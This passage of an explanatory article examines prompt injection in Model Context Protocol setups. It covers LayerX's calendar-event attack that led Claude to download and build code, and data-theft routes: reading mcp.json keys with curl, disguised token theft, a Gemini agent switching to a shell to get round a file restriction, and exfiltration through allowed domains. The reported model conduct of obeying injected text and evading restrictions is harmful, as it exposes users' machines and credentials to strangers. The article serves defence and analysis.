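# The risk of combining external data connectors with local command tools in the Model Context Protocol

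## How the Model Context Protocol connects an AI model to data and tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and to programs that act for the user. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. To let a model read a calendar or query a database, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which any application that supports the protocol can then use. In July 2026 the protocol's maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build on it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

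People often connect several servers with different functions at once. A data connector brings in outside content, such as email, calendar entries, chat messages or web pages. Much of this content is untrusted, meaning that someone other than the user or the operator could have written it. A command tool runs programs or shell commands on a computer. When one session contains both, a stranger who can get text to the model may be able to run commands on the user's machine or extract private data from it.

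### Hosts, clients, servers and tools

The host is the AI application the user works in, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. It holds the model and creates a separate component, called a client, to connect to each server. A server may be a program on the user's machine or a service on the internet. Most servers offer tools, which are named functions that the model can call through the host.

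Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. The host keeps the full history and combines the material from the servers. A calendar server and a command server therefore never exchange messages directly. Anything that passes between them goes through the host and, in practice, through the model, which reads the conversation.

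### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user asks, "What is on my calendar today?" The exchange follows the same steps as the weather example in the Model Context Protocol's documentation.

Before the question arrives, the host's client sends the calendar server a `tools/list` request. The server replies with each tool's name, what it does and which inputs it expects. The reply might describe a tool called `list_events` that takes a date. The host sends the same request to every other server and merges the replies into one list for the model. If the user has also installed a command tool, the list includes both `list_events` and an entry such as `run_command`.

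The model receives the question together with the list. It produces a structured request for `list_events`, which the client sends to the server in roughly this form:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_events",
    "arguments": { "date": "2026-12-07" }
  }
}
```

The server looks up the date and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
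  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "09:30 Dentist\n14:00 Budget review, invited by Dana. Note: please bring the October figures."
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds this text to the conversation and runs the model again. The model's context (the text it reads to produce its next output) now contains the user's question, the model's own request and the server's reply. The model answers that the user has a dentist's appointment at 9:30 and a budget review at 2:00.

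Dana wrote the note about the October figures, and the user may never have seen it. The note is also worded as an instruction. To handle it properly, the model has to make the inference, easy in this case, that Dana is addressing a person who will attend a meeting, not asking software to search the disk for a spreadsheet.

### The model chooses which tools to call

In a conventional program, a calendar entry can reach the command line only if a programmer writes code that sends it there. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes MCP tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and invoke them automatically, based on the context and the user's prompts. A model asked to move a meeting might read the calendar, look up a colleague's address and send an email, in an order that no programmer specified. Such a sequence, in which the output of one call influences the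 next, is called a toolchain. A careful developer could review all the tools in a host that has 20, but hardly every sequence, since there are 400 possible two-call sequences alone, counting those that use the same tool twice.

Passing output from one tool into another is also part of normal use. In the specification's shopping cart example, one tool creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model must then pass to the tool that adds an item. The protocol's maintainers report that this works better than keeping state hidden in the connection, because the model can see the identifier and pass it between tools. A complete ban on letting one tool's output influence another tool's input would break much of what people use the protocol for.

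Under the specification, there "SHOULD" always be a person in the loop who can refuse a tool call. In such standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that implementers may depart from for good reason, while "MUST" marks a requirement. The protocol doesn't prescribe an interface for this check, so each host's developers decide when to ask the user and what to show.

### Remote and local servers

A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the host reaches it over the network. The host usually needs a token, a credential that it presents with each request. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for standards on AI agents, a desktop assistant opens a user's file store. An authorization server, which may belong to a different organisation, issues the token, and the MCP server checks it and enforces its limits.

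Those limits take the form of scopes, which are named permissions. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives an example in which a client without permission to change files receives an error identifying the missing scope, `files:write`. The server must also reject any token that the authorization server issued for use elsewhere. A calendar token does not work at the file store, and it does not let anyone run commands on the user's laptop. However, authorization is optional for implementations of the protocol, and scopes only help if they are narrow. If a user grants full access to a mailbox, the model can reach all of it.

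Under the Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client launches a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output streams. Under the authorization rules, such servers should not use the token scheme and should instead take credentials from their environment, meaning settings and keys already on the machine.

The stdio rules do not limit which files or network addresses the new process can reach. On an ordinary desktop system, a program started by the user's application runs under the user's account and, unless confined, can open whatever the user can. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers "may have direct access to the user's system". Many local servers do something modest with that access, and a tool that only reports the time offers an attacker little. The possible damage depends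 on each server's operating-system rights, credentials and network access.

Installing a local server used to require a terminal and some editing of configuration files, which kept most non-technical users away. Desktop extensions removed that obstacle. Anthropic describes the new procedure for Claude Desktop as downloading a file, double-clicking it and pressing "Install". The file, with the ending `.mcpb`, is an ordinary zip archive. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025), whose maintainers took over the format from Anthropic (it was previously called DXT), a basic bundle contains:

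- `manifest.json`, a required file that describes the server and its capabilities;
- the server itself, written in Node.js or Python or compiled to a binary;
- the software libraries on which the server depends;
- an icon, if the developer wants one.

Both organisations compare the bundles to browser extensions, which is a fair description of how they are packaged and installed. Each bundle still gives the user a local MCP server. According to Anthropic's developer guide, such a server runs on the user's machine, communicates over stdio, works offline and doesn't require OAuth, the token system that remote servers use. The guide calls bundles the secondary route for distribution and recommends remote servers to developers who want a place in Anthropic's directory. For the user, though, adding a program that can run shell commands may now take the same few clicks as adding a calendar connector.

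### Instructions hidden in data

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if the user had given them. The attacker doesn't need to type anything into the host, because a data connector will deliver the email or web page that contains the instructions. If Dana's note had told the assistant to open the user's files and run a program, those instructions would have reached the model by the same route as the request for the October figures.

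Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed fragments of query language into web forms, and the database executed them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. A host can put markers around tool output, and developers can train a model to treat the text between them as untrusted. These measures make the model less likely to follow malicious instructions, but they can't guarantee that it won't, because it processes the markers and the malicious text in the same computation as the user's request.

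Users often want the model to act on instructions it finds in data, which creates a further difficulty that better markers would not remove. For example, a user might reasonably ask the model to "read this morning's minutes and do the tasks assigned to me" when someone else wrote the minutes. The model then has to judge whether a given sentence is part of what the user meant to delegate, and an attacker can word a sentence to look as if it is.

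The protocol's maintainers acknowledge the problem in a March 2026 post on tool annotations, the labels servers use to describe their tools. They write that models cannot "reliably" tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has embedded in a web page, email or calendar event (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A model may ignore many injected instructions, but the user has no guarantee that it will ignore the next one, and a stranger can easily send another calendar invitation.

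The post mentions a demonstration that combined a malicious Google Calendar event with a local tool for running code, and it treats the code tool as the decisive part. If an AI agent has unrestricted access to a shell, a single injected instruction can lead it to exfiltrate private data, meaning send it to someone not entitled to it. This is true whether the shell came through MCP or was part of the host from the start. According to the maintainers, MCP makes such combinations easier to assemble. Users routinely mix tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session, and whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else the model can call.

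### The specification of 28 July 2026

The current version of the specification appeared on 28 July 2026, and Anthropic began rolling out support across its Claude products the same day, as it announced in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The main change is a stateless core. In earlier versions, each connection began with a handshake and could maintain a session. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) now requires every request to include all the information needed to process it, and a server must not infer anything from earlier requests. Operators can therefore run many copies of a server and let any copy handle any request. The security company Akamai says the revision also eliminates protocol-level session hijacking, in which an attacker takes over another user's session identifier.

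"Stateless" describes the link between client and server. The host still keeps the conversation, so a calendar note the model read earlier can influence a command it requests now. The command server receives a tool name and arguments, but the protocol does not give it a record of what the model read before choosing them. The revision changed little here, because earlier versions also kept the conversation from servers.

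The other large group of changes concerns authorization. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six refinements, none of them a fundamentally new concept. One requires clients to check which authority issued an authorization response whenever the response names it. Another ties a client's credentials to the authority that issued them. These rules make it harder to misuse a token or present it in the wrong place. They don't stop a call that the model makes because of an injected instruction, since that call carries the same valid token as a call the user wanted.

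The revisions listed in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) and the specification's pages on architecture and tools contain no rule that separates untrusted tool output from later privileged calls. Servers must "sanitize tool outputs", and clients should "validate tool results before passing to LLM", but the page on tools does not define a test for hostile instructions. It describes how to check a result against a schema, a formal statement of the result's structure. If a schema requires an event's description to be a string of text, an instruction to run a program would meet that requirement. Tool results can also carry labels for intended audience, priority and time of modification, but there is no label for who wrote the text or how far to trust it.

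A proposal written by people at GitHub and OpenAI would add trust and sensitivity labels, but the Model Context Protocol's working list still showed it as a draft in spring 2026. For now, the architecture makes the host responsible for security policy and for interactions between servers, and the host's developers decide what that policy should be.

This risk can arise even when every component works as designed. The calendar server returns the invitation exactly as the sender wrote it, the host adds it to the conversation, and the command tool runs the command it receives. The risk therefore differs from that of a malicious server, which is built to attack the people who install it, for instance with a hidden command in the one-click installation that a security proposal to the Model Context Protocol describes. It also differs from a coding flaw, which is an error in a legitimate server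 that an attacker exploits and a programmer can correct.

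## How a calendar invitation can lead to a command on the user's computer

On 9 February 2026, the security company LayerX published a demonstration in which the text of a Google Calendar event led Claude to download a program and run it on the user's computer. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* classes the result as remote code execution, meaning that an outsider can run a program they choose on someone else's computer.

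### The event and the request

The demonstration needed two changes to a standard copy of Claude Desktop. The Google Calendar connector comes with the application but stays off until the user enables it and signs in to Google. The command tool, Desktop Commander, is a separate extension that the user must install. Another security company, Geordie AI, stresses in *Claude Desktop Extensions RCE Vulnerability* that a default installation of Claude Desktop cannot execute code.

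According to Anthropic, an extension is automatically available in a user's conversations once it is installed, so one added for a programming job is also available when the user asks about a dentist's appointment.

The event was titled "Task Management", and its text contained instructions to copy the contents of a public code repository into a folder on the computer and then run the included build file. LayerX says it used no hidden text or disguised wording and was looking for the most generic event that would work. The user sent only one message, asking Claude to check the latest events in Google Calendar "and then take care of it for me".

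### From the event to a running program

First, an outsider's text has to get into the calendar. The sender writes a title, a time and a description, and the calendar service stores them beside the user's own appointments. LayerX starts with the event already in the calendar and doesn't describe sending an invitation from a stranger's account. According to Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, the security firm Miggo had described a month earlier how attackers could use calendar invitations to reach and leak private data through Gemini, Google's AI model. The first defense is a Google Calendar setting that can keep invitations from unknown senders off the calendar until the user responds. That doesn't help if the attacker has taken over a colleague's account, or if someone with editing rights to a shared calendar adds the event directly.

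Next, the user types the request, and the model replies with a call to the calendar tool. Nothing hostile has reached the model yet, so the useful safeguard at this step is to limit which tools the host gives it. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* describes switches that turn each connected service on or off for a single conversation. Without the command tool, the model could still misread the event, but it could not run commands.

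The calendar server's reply brings the two steps under "Task Management" into the model's context, and a scanner could examine them at that point. Anthropic now scans all untrusted content that enters the model's context in Cowork, its product for delegating longer tasks, according to its *Use Claude Cowork safely*. LayerX's event would be hard for such a scanner to catch because programmers routinely ask each other to fetch a repository and build it. Anthropic's own example of prompt injection is an email that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and transfer $1,000, which no honest sender would write.

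The model then runs again with the event in its context. The attack succeeds at this step because the model responds to a stranger's text, which it received as calendar data, by requesting to run a command. It could instead have listed the event with the others and asked the user whether to act on it. Anthropic trains its models to recognise and refuse malicious instructions, but in the demonstration the model followed the ones in the event.

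The host can ask the user to confirm the model's request before passing it on. Such an approval prompt would have shown someone who had asked about their calendar that Claude was about to fetch code from the internet, but no prompt appeared. LayerX presents this as a missing safeguard, but an Anthropic spokesperson said in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* that the user must have installed the tools and "granted permission to run them without prompts", a setting called auto-approval. Both accounts could be true, because LayerX does not say how it had set the permissions on its test machine.

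Finally, the command tool runs the command. The download puts the attacker's files on the disk, and the build program then runs the commands in the attacker's build file. Programmers use build files to assemble software from its parts, but the files can contain any command. The calendar event therefore doesn't have to include any harmful code. The attacker can keep the code in the repository and change it after the event has arrived. A user who saw an approval prompt for the build would learn only that Claude was about to build something.

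A sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. It could have blocked the download or kept the new program away from the user's documents, but Claude Desktop's extensions run without one. They have the privileges of the user's own account, as Geordie AI specifies, so LayerX's phrase "full system privileges" is a slight overstatement.

### Why calendars and email are easy to reach

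Email and calendars accept text from outside by design, so an attacker needs only the user's address, which many people make public. Putting text on a company's website or in its database usually requires breaking in. The calendar connector also fetches events using access the user granted, so the request passes permission checks even when an attacker wrote the event.

Calendar entries have some further advantages for an attacker. People often see only the title and time of an event, while the model may receive the whole description. An event can also stay in the calendar until the user next asks about it, so the attacker does not need to know when that will be. Calendars and inboxes are also full of tasks and requests, so an instruction looks normal there.

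The wording of the user's request also matters. If the user had asked only for a list of the day's appointments, a command to build software would have been unrelated, so the model would have had some reason to ignore it. "Take care of it" gives the model no such reason, because the user hasn't said what "it" refers to. The model has to work that out from the calendar, where it finds an event called "Task Management" with a list of tasks. In effect, the user has let the calendar's contents, some of which a stranger wrote, define the job.

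LayerX argues that a human assistant would take the request to mean sorting out scheduling conflicts. That is probably true for most office workers, though some people put chores for themselves in their calendars and would be glad if software did them. A human assistant would also notice who had sent the event and wonder why a stranger was assigning work. A more specific request narrows what the model could plausibly treat as permitted, but doesn't guarantee that it will stay within those limits.

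### "Zero-click" and the score of 10.0

LayerX called the flaw "zero-click" and rated it 10.0, the highest possible score in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). This industry standard rates flaws by how an attacker reaches them, what the attack requires and how much damage it does. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, told Infosecurity Magazine that he had assigned the score himself, using versions 3.0 and 4.0 of the standard.

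Under version 3.0, an attack can score 10.0 only if it needs no action from the user. In the demonstration, the calendar event had no effect until the user typed a request. Changing user interaction from "none" to "required", and leaving every other entry at its worst value, lowers the score to 9.6, which is still in the "critical" band (9.0 and above).

Geordie AI lowers the score further, to between 7.6 and 8.0, because the user must also have enabled the calendar connector, installed an execution tool and granted permissions to both. It does not publish the individual entries behind that range. The deduction for configuration is also debatable, since version 3.1 of the standard tells scorers to assume that the vulnerable configuration is in place. A base score describes how severe a flaw is for the people exposed to it, not how many people are exposed. The higher figure is more accurate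 for someone with both tools installed and prompts switched off, while someone with no command tool isn't exposed to this attack.

"Zero-click" normally describes an attack that succeeds without any action by the victim, such as a message that takes over a phone on arrival. Geordie AI contrasts LayerX's attack with Log4Shell, a flaw discovered in 2021 in widely used logging software, which let an attacker run code on a server by sending it a request, with no human involved. The label is literally true of LayerX's attack, since the victim does not click a link or confirm anything, but it is misleading because the victim starts the process.

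Still, the victim made the kind of request that people install a calendar connector to make, which is very different from opening a suspicious attachment. Advice to be careful about what one clicks on would not have helped. The label would also be nearly accurate for a user who automates the request. Cowork gained scheduled tasks on 25 February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Someone who schedules a task to deal with new calendar events every morning types the request once, and a hostile event might arrive weeks later. LayerX did not test that case.

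A larger gap in the evidence is that LayerX doesn't show how reliably the attack works. It writes that an attacker can trigger the flaw "reliably", but it reports no number of trials or successes and doesn't name the Claude model it used. A conventional exploit tends to behave the same way each time on the same software, whereas a model's response can vary with small changes in wording, as LayerX notes, and from one model to the next. The demonstration shows that the attack worked at least once. How often it would work now is unknown, partly because Anthropic has released several generations of models since February. LayerX also doesn't explain how it counted the more than 10,000 active users and 50 affected extensions it reports, or say how many of those users had combined a data connector with a command tool and turned off the prompts.

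LayerX also had a commercial interest in the story. LayerX's *Enterprise Browser Security* lists protection against prompt injection among the company's products, and the network security company Akamai completed its purchase of LayerX on 2 July 2026 for about $205 million (Akamai, 2026). This is a reason to treat the label and the score with some caution. It casts less doubt on the demonstration, since neither Anthropic nor anyone interviewed for CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) disputed the facts.

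### Who should have prevented it

Anthropic declined to fix the problem and told LayerX that it "falls outside our current threat model", Infosecurity Magazine reported. A threat model is a developer's account of which attackers and failures a product should withstand. Anthropic described the MCP integration in Claude Desktop as a local development tool, whose users choose which servers to run and what to permit. It advised users to be as cautious with it as with any third-party software. The company also told Security Boulevard that the user's configuration choices and the computer's existing security controls define the security boundary.

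LayerX's account of the refusal focuses more on the product's purpose. According to The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, LayerX said Anthropic considered the behaviour consistent with a design that favours autonomy and cooperation between extensions.

Anthropic is right about the preconditions, and LayerX should have stated them. But Anthropic's description of a local development tool fits poorly with extensions it designed for people who would never edit a configuration file. Its comparison with third-party software also directs the user's attention to the wrong place. A careful person who installs a program asks whether its maker is trustworthy, and Desktop Commander would pass that test in this case. The danger came from having it in the same session as a calendar, which normal software vetting would not bring up. Switching prompts off is not unusual either. Anthropic's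 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, have at some point bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands.

The outside experts who spoke to CSO Online disagreed about where the fault lies. Roy Ben Alta, chief executive of the AI company Oakie.ai and a former director of AI at Meta, thought the complaint that Anthropic had "declined to fix" the flaw missed the point. He argued that agents exist to chain actions, and that any agent with both outside data and local execution offers similar attack paths. He wanted companies to control which extensions their staff install, as they would with other privileged software, but he also said Anthropic should improve its permission boundaries.

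Rock Lambros, who runs the security firm RockCyber, and Frank Dickson of the market research firm IDC both rejected the idea that the problem is inherent in autonomous agents. Lambros pointed out that Anthropic had already built a sandbox for Claude Code and then shipped desktop extensions without one. He called the result predictable when an agent can pass material from a harmless data source to a privileged tool without confirmation. Dickson attributed the problem to a young software company moving into a field whose implications it didn't understand, and said that Anthropic "does not get a pass". He nevertheless expected such mistakes from start-ups and advised organisations to prepare for them.

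Steven Eric Fisher, a former director of cybersecurity at Walmart, said that desktop extensions do not manage identity and privileges as a mature operating system does, and that a company's own IT department can't add what is missing. But he also thought the lack of a common standard was partly to blame, because without one, any single AI company could produce only a patchwork of its own rules.

Much of this disagreement is about whether Anthropic could have fixed the problem without ruining the product. Geordie AI considers three remedies: ending autonomous tool chaining, separating the privileges of different servers, and building a dependable defence against prompt injection. It concludes that each would either destroy functionality or require solving an open problem. That list leaves out the more modest remedy of requiring the user to confirm a few dangerous actions, with no option to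 turn the confirmation off. Later in the same analysis, Geordie AI does recommend explicit human authorisation for code execution.

Anthropic already uses such confirmations elsewhere. According to Anthropic, Cowork always asks before it permanently deletes a file, whatever mode the user has chosen. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* says that Claude asks before it downloads a file, even if the user has allowed all actions on a website. A similar rule for commands that Claude runs after reading outside content would have interrupted LayerX's attack without affecting most chains of tools. It would also have annoyed programmers who run hundreds of commands a day, and a user who is tired of prompts may approve the wrong one.

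LayerX's claim that rival products handle this better is harder to assess. Paz told CSO Online that he had compared the extensions with Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot, and that those products ask for permission before going beyond the user's explicit instruction. He gave no details of the tests. His colleague Eyal Arazi explained that most of the competing agents work inside a browser, which is itself a sandbox, so an attacker who takes over the agent still can't run programs on the operating system. This supports sandboxing, but it doesn't show that another company's model would have resisted the calendar event if given a command tool and told to run without asking for permission.

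LayerX and Anthropic disagree less about consent than their statements suggest. LayerX writes that calendar data should never pass automatically to a privileged tool without "explicit, informed user consent at minimum once". Anthropic can reply that the user consented by turning the prompts off. But that user agreed to let Claude run commands for their own work. Nobody asked them whether Claude could also run commands from a stranger's invitation, and the setting, as Anthropic describes it, does not distinguish between the two.

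Paz proposed a "shared responsibility" model to Infosecurity Magazine. The term comes from cloud computing, where the provider secures the underlying service and the customer secures what they build on it. Applied here, the model would make users and their employers responsible for which tools they connect, and the host's developer responsible for what happens between the tools, because only the host handles both the calendar text and the command. This seems fairer than leaving everything to the user's configuration, and it fits the protocol's design, which assigns security policy to the host.

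The trade-off between usefulness and risk will remain however responsibility is divided. Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro pointed to a rule of thumb, The Decoder reported. An agent should have only two of these four capabilities at once: communicating with the outside, reaching sensitive data, processing untrusted content and storing information long-term. A calendar connector and an unrestricted command tool supply at least three. Schneider accepted that people may knowingly take a greater risk for a more useful agent, but he objected to taking that risk without thinking about it.

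### What Anthropic has changed since

As of early December 2026, desktop extensions still appear to run without a sandbox. Anthropic tells users that local MCP servers in extensions and plugins run "with the same permissions as any other program you run". Its current instructions for installing extensions describe administrator controls and a directory of reviewed tools, but don't mention a sandbox. The release notes from February to mid-November don't mention one either, though Anthropic may have added one without announcing it there.

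The software around the extensions has changed more. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that Claude's own shell commands in Cowork run either on Anthropic's servers or inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. If the model in LayerX's demonstration had used that shell, the attacker's program would have started there rather than directly on the user's computer. Cowork had this isolation when it launched in January 2026, so it was not a response to LayerX. The isolation also does not cover local MCP servers, which run directly on the user's device. Most Cowork tasks now run in the cloud, but they can still use those servers whenever the desktop application is open and connected, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. A calendar event could therefore still lead to a command on the user's computer if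 Desktop Commander is installed there and the model and the permissions allow the call.

Anthropic has also added more checks between the model and its tools. In Cowork's "Automatically approve" mode, Claude reviews each action before it runs and blocks those it judges unsafe. Users who dislike prompts can choose this mode instead of "Skip all approvals", which is still available and removes the review. Claude can make mistakes when reviewing actions, and Anthropic warns that it could act on injected instructions before the user notices.

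Companies have firmer controls than individuals. By default, members of organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans cannot give a connector's write tools standing permission in Cowork, and Cowork ignores any such permission they saved earlier, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. This is close to the confirmation Lambros wanted. However, the rule refers to connector tools, and Anthropic does not say whether it covers a command tool installed as a desktop extension. Since May 2026, Enterprise administrators have also been able to choose which connectors, and which individual tools on them, each group of employees may use.

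Administrators can block desktop extensions on company computers or restrict staff to an approved list. The list existed by December 2025, before LayerX published its report, and Anthropic's *Enabling and using the desktop extension allowlist* describes it as off by default. When an administrator turns it on, the application deletes the extensions already installed and lets staff install only approved ones. Administrators approve each extension separately, so a company that approves Desktop Commander lets staff run it alongside whatever data connectors they use.

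Anthropic's advice to users has moved closer to LayerX's diagnosis. Anthropic now says that a successful injection requires Claude to be able both to read content from outside the sources the user trusts and to take actions that could harm the user. The calendar and the command tool closely match these two conditions. In the same guidance, Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf.

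## How the same combination lets private data out

LayerX's calendar event led Claude to run a program. A differently worded event could have led it to read one of the user's files and send the contents to a stranger, using the same calendar connector and command tool. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described the general conditions for this kind of theft.

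### The lethal trifecta

The trifecta consists of three capabilities that are dangerous when one agent has them all:

- access to the user's private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry data away.

Stealing private data through an agent requires three things: untrusted content that carries the attacker's instructions, access to private data, and a way to send that data out. An agent that reads only the user's own notes never receives the attacker's instructions. An agent that browses the web without access to private data may follow those instructions, but it has no private data to send. An agent that has read both a hostile email and the user's bank statement but cannot send anything out can at most repeat the statement to the user.

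This argument holds even if the model obeys every instruction it reads. Willison would not rely on a model to resist prompt injection. Sellers of filtering products often claim to catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version works.

In August 2026, however, Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions automatically instead of asking the user. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran the tests. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that auto mode could stop a project's setup notes from sending the agent to a malicious software package. The result is good evidence that attacks like the ones tested now rarely work on those models. Removing a capability would also stop attacks that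 nobody has thought of yet, provided it is fully removed.

It is hard to establish that an agent cannot communicate with the outside. Any tool that makes a web request can send data out, because the model can put the data in the web address and the server's owner can read it in a log. This can happen when the agent loads an image or when the user clicks a link it provides. Data can also leave when the agent writes to a place the attacker can read. Willison describes a scenario from the company General Analysis in which a developer asks an agent to list support tickets from a database. One ticket contains instructions to read a private table and add its contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can see them. Setting the database server to read-only prevents the agent from adding that message.

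Even so, Willison considers outside communication the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that became available in June 2026, restricts it by limiting outgoing network requests. Such limits can leave gaps. Claude's tool for fetching web pages refused addresses the model had composed itself, but it followed links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following one link after another. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

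### From a social-media post to stolen keys

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) divides the theft into three phases. First the attacker's text enters the model's context (ingestion), then the model reads private data (collection), and finally it sends that data out (disclosure).

In their example, a user has connected tools for searching a social network, reading local files and sending email. The user asks for the latest posts about "IEEE S&P", a computer security conference. An attacker has already published a post containing that phrase, so the search finds it. In the post, the attacker also asks any AI assistant that processes it to perform a "routine diagnostic" by reading the local file `mcp.json` and then emailing the contents to a given address for a "security audit".

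The ingestion phase ends when the search tool returns the post. In the collection phase, the model calls the file reader to open `mcp.json`. This file holds the host's MCP configuration, including API keys, the secret codes that programs use to identify themselves to online services. The attacker needs to know only the file's name, which is the same on many computers. In the disclosure phase, the model copies the file's contents into an email and sends it.

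If tool calls run without approval, the user sees only the search results they asked for. Meanwhile, the attacker has the keys and can use them from another computer until someone revokes them.

The attacker can also disguise what they want the model to steal. The security company Zenity Labs planted instructions in a support ticket, which reached a developer's coding assistant through an MCP server for Jira, a program for tracking work. Models often refuse to steal API keys, as Willison notes, so Zenity Labs told the assistant to find a "rotten apple" in the developer's files. It described an apple as a long string beginning with "eyJ", as a common type of access token does. At least some of the time, the assistant found the token and sent it out.

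### How a command tool serves all three phases

The social-media example uses a different tool for each phase, but a single command tool can carry out all three. Zhao and colleagues show this with a tool called `execute-command`, which runs whatever command the model gives it. The model can use `curl`, a standard program for transferring data, to fetch a web page that may contain the attacker's instructions. It can then print the configuration file with `cat mcp.json` and use `curl` again to upload the keys to the attacker's server. Programmers use both commands every day, so neither looks suspicious on its own.

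A session with only a command tool therefore has the whole trifecta once the user asks the model to fetch a page that a stranger could have written. Adding a calendar connector makes the attack easier, because the attacker no longer has to wait for the user to request a particular page.

A command tool can also get around restrictions on other tools, so private data can remain accessible even when a user blocks the file reader. In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's AI code editor. A web page that posed as a technical guide contained instructions to collect the user's cloud credentials. The project's settings prevented Antigravity's file-reading tools from opening the file that held them. According to Willison's account, Google's Gemini model then switched to the command tool to print the file, because that tool operated at a lower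 level and might not have the same restriction.

### Three routes compared

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, point out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its tools. Several combinations lead to the same theft, and they differ in which tool performs each phase:

| Route | Brings in the instructions | Reads private data | Sends it out |
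|---|---|---|---|
| Command tool that sends data itself | Calendar connector | Command tool | Command tool |
| File reader and email sender | Web page reader | File reader | Email sender |
| Single mail server | Mail server | Mail server | Mail server |

With a command tool, a single command can both read a file and upload it. If approval prompts are on, the user might see only one prompt, showing a line of code that many people couldn't interpret. With auto-approval, they would see an answer about their calendar and perhaps an extra entry in the list of tool calls. The command can also send the file's contents straight from the disk to the attacker without putting them in the model's context, in which case a host that scans tool results for secrets would find nothing.

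Blocking the command tool's network access closes this route, as long as no other tool in the session can send data. A calendar connector that can invite guests to new events, for example, could also send data out. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code restricts network access by sending all internet traffic through a proxy, an intermediary program that limits which domains a command can reach. The sandbox stops commands from changing files outside the working folder but not from reading them, so its protection against theft comes mainly from the network rule. IT staff at the University of Vermont warn that users' most common mistake is assuming the sandbox also blocks reading.

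Even a trusted domain on the permitted list can let data out. In January 2026, PromptArmor found that Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers. Willison reported that the attacker's instructions included their own Anthropic API key, which Claude used to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Extensions that run without a sandbox, such as Desktop Commander in LayerX's demonstration, have no such list to adjust. The simplest safeguard for their users is to switch off the command tool for the conversation, which removes both access to local files and a way to send data out.

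**File reader and email sender.** After the attacker's text arrives, the theft takes at least two tool calls, one to read the file and one to email it. If the user must approve each call, the second prompt would give them a good chance to notice the theft, because it could show an unfamiliar address and a message full of keys. If calls are approved automatically, the main trace would probably be a copy in the sent-mail folder. Zhao and colleagues tested this combination with automatic approval on and the attacker's instructions in a web page, and data was sent out in eight of ten attempts.

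Removing the model's ability to send email stops data from leaving this way. A mail server could let the model save drafts and leave the user to send them, with little inconvenience to people who mainly want help with writing. Removing only the file reader would protect the user's files, but many mail servers that send messages can also read the inbox, so an attacker could ask for emails instead.

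A single mail server can also provide the whole trifecta. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which recommends limiting how many risky properties an agent combines, describes an assistant called Email-Bot that summarises new messages, searches old ones and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The user, who asked for a summary of new mail, sees the summary and perhaps some calls to the mail server, which they expected the assistant to use. The stolen messages could include password-reset links, as in one of Willison's examples, where the attacker also asks the assistant to delete the originals from the inbox.

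Zhao and colleagues got this to work in three of ten attempts with a Microsoft 365 server. They used one tool to read the hostile email, another to list earlier messages and a third to send them.

Meta describes three ways to stop the attack on Email-Bot. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to sensitive data, or send new messages only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. The first is awkward because people want help with mail from strangers, and the second would remove most of what an email assistant does. The third is the most practical because the assistant can still summarize and search mail.

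Choosing trusted recipients is harder than it sounds, though. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, presumably because such messages seem safe. In May 2026, Willison described an attack in which one of these messages contained images hosted on outside websites. When the user opened the message, the image requests could send those websites links to the user's private files, and anyone with the links could download the files.

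### A change that outlasts the session

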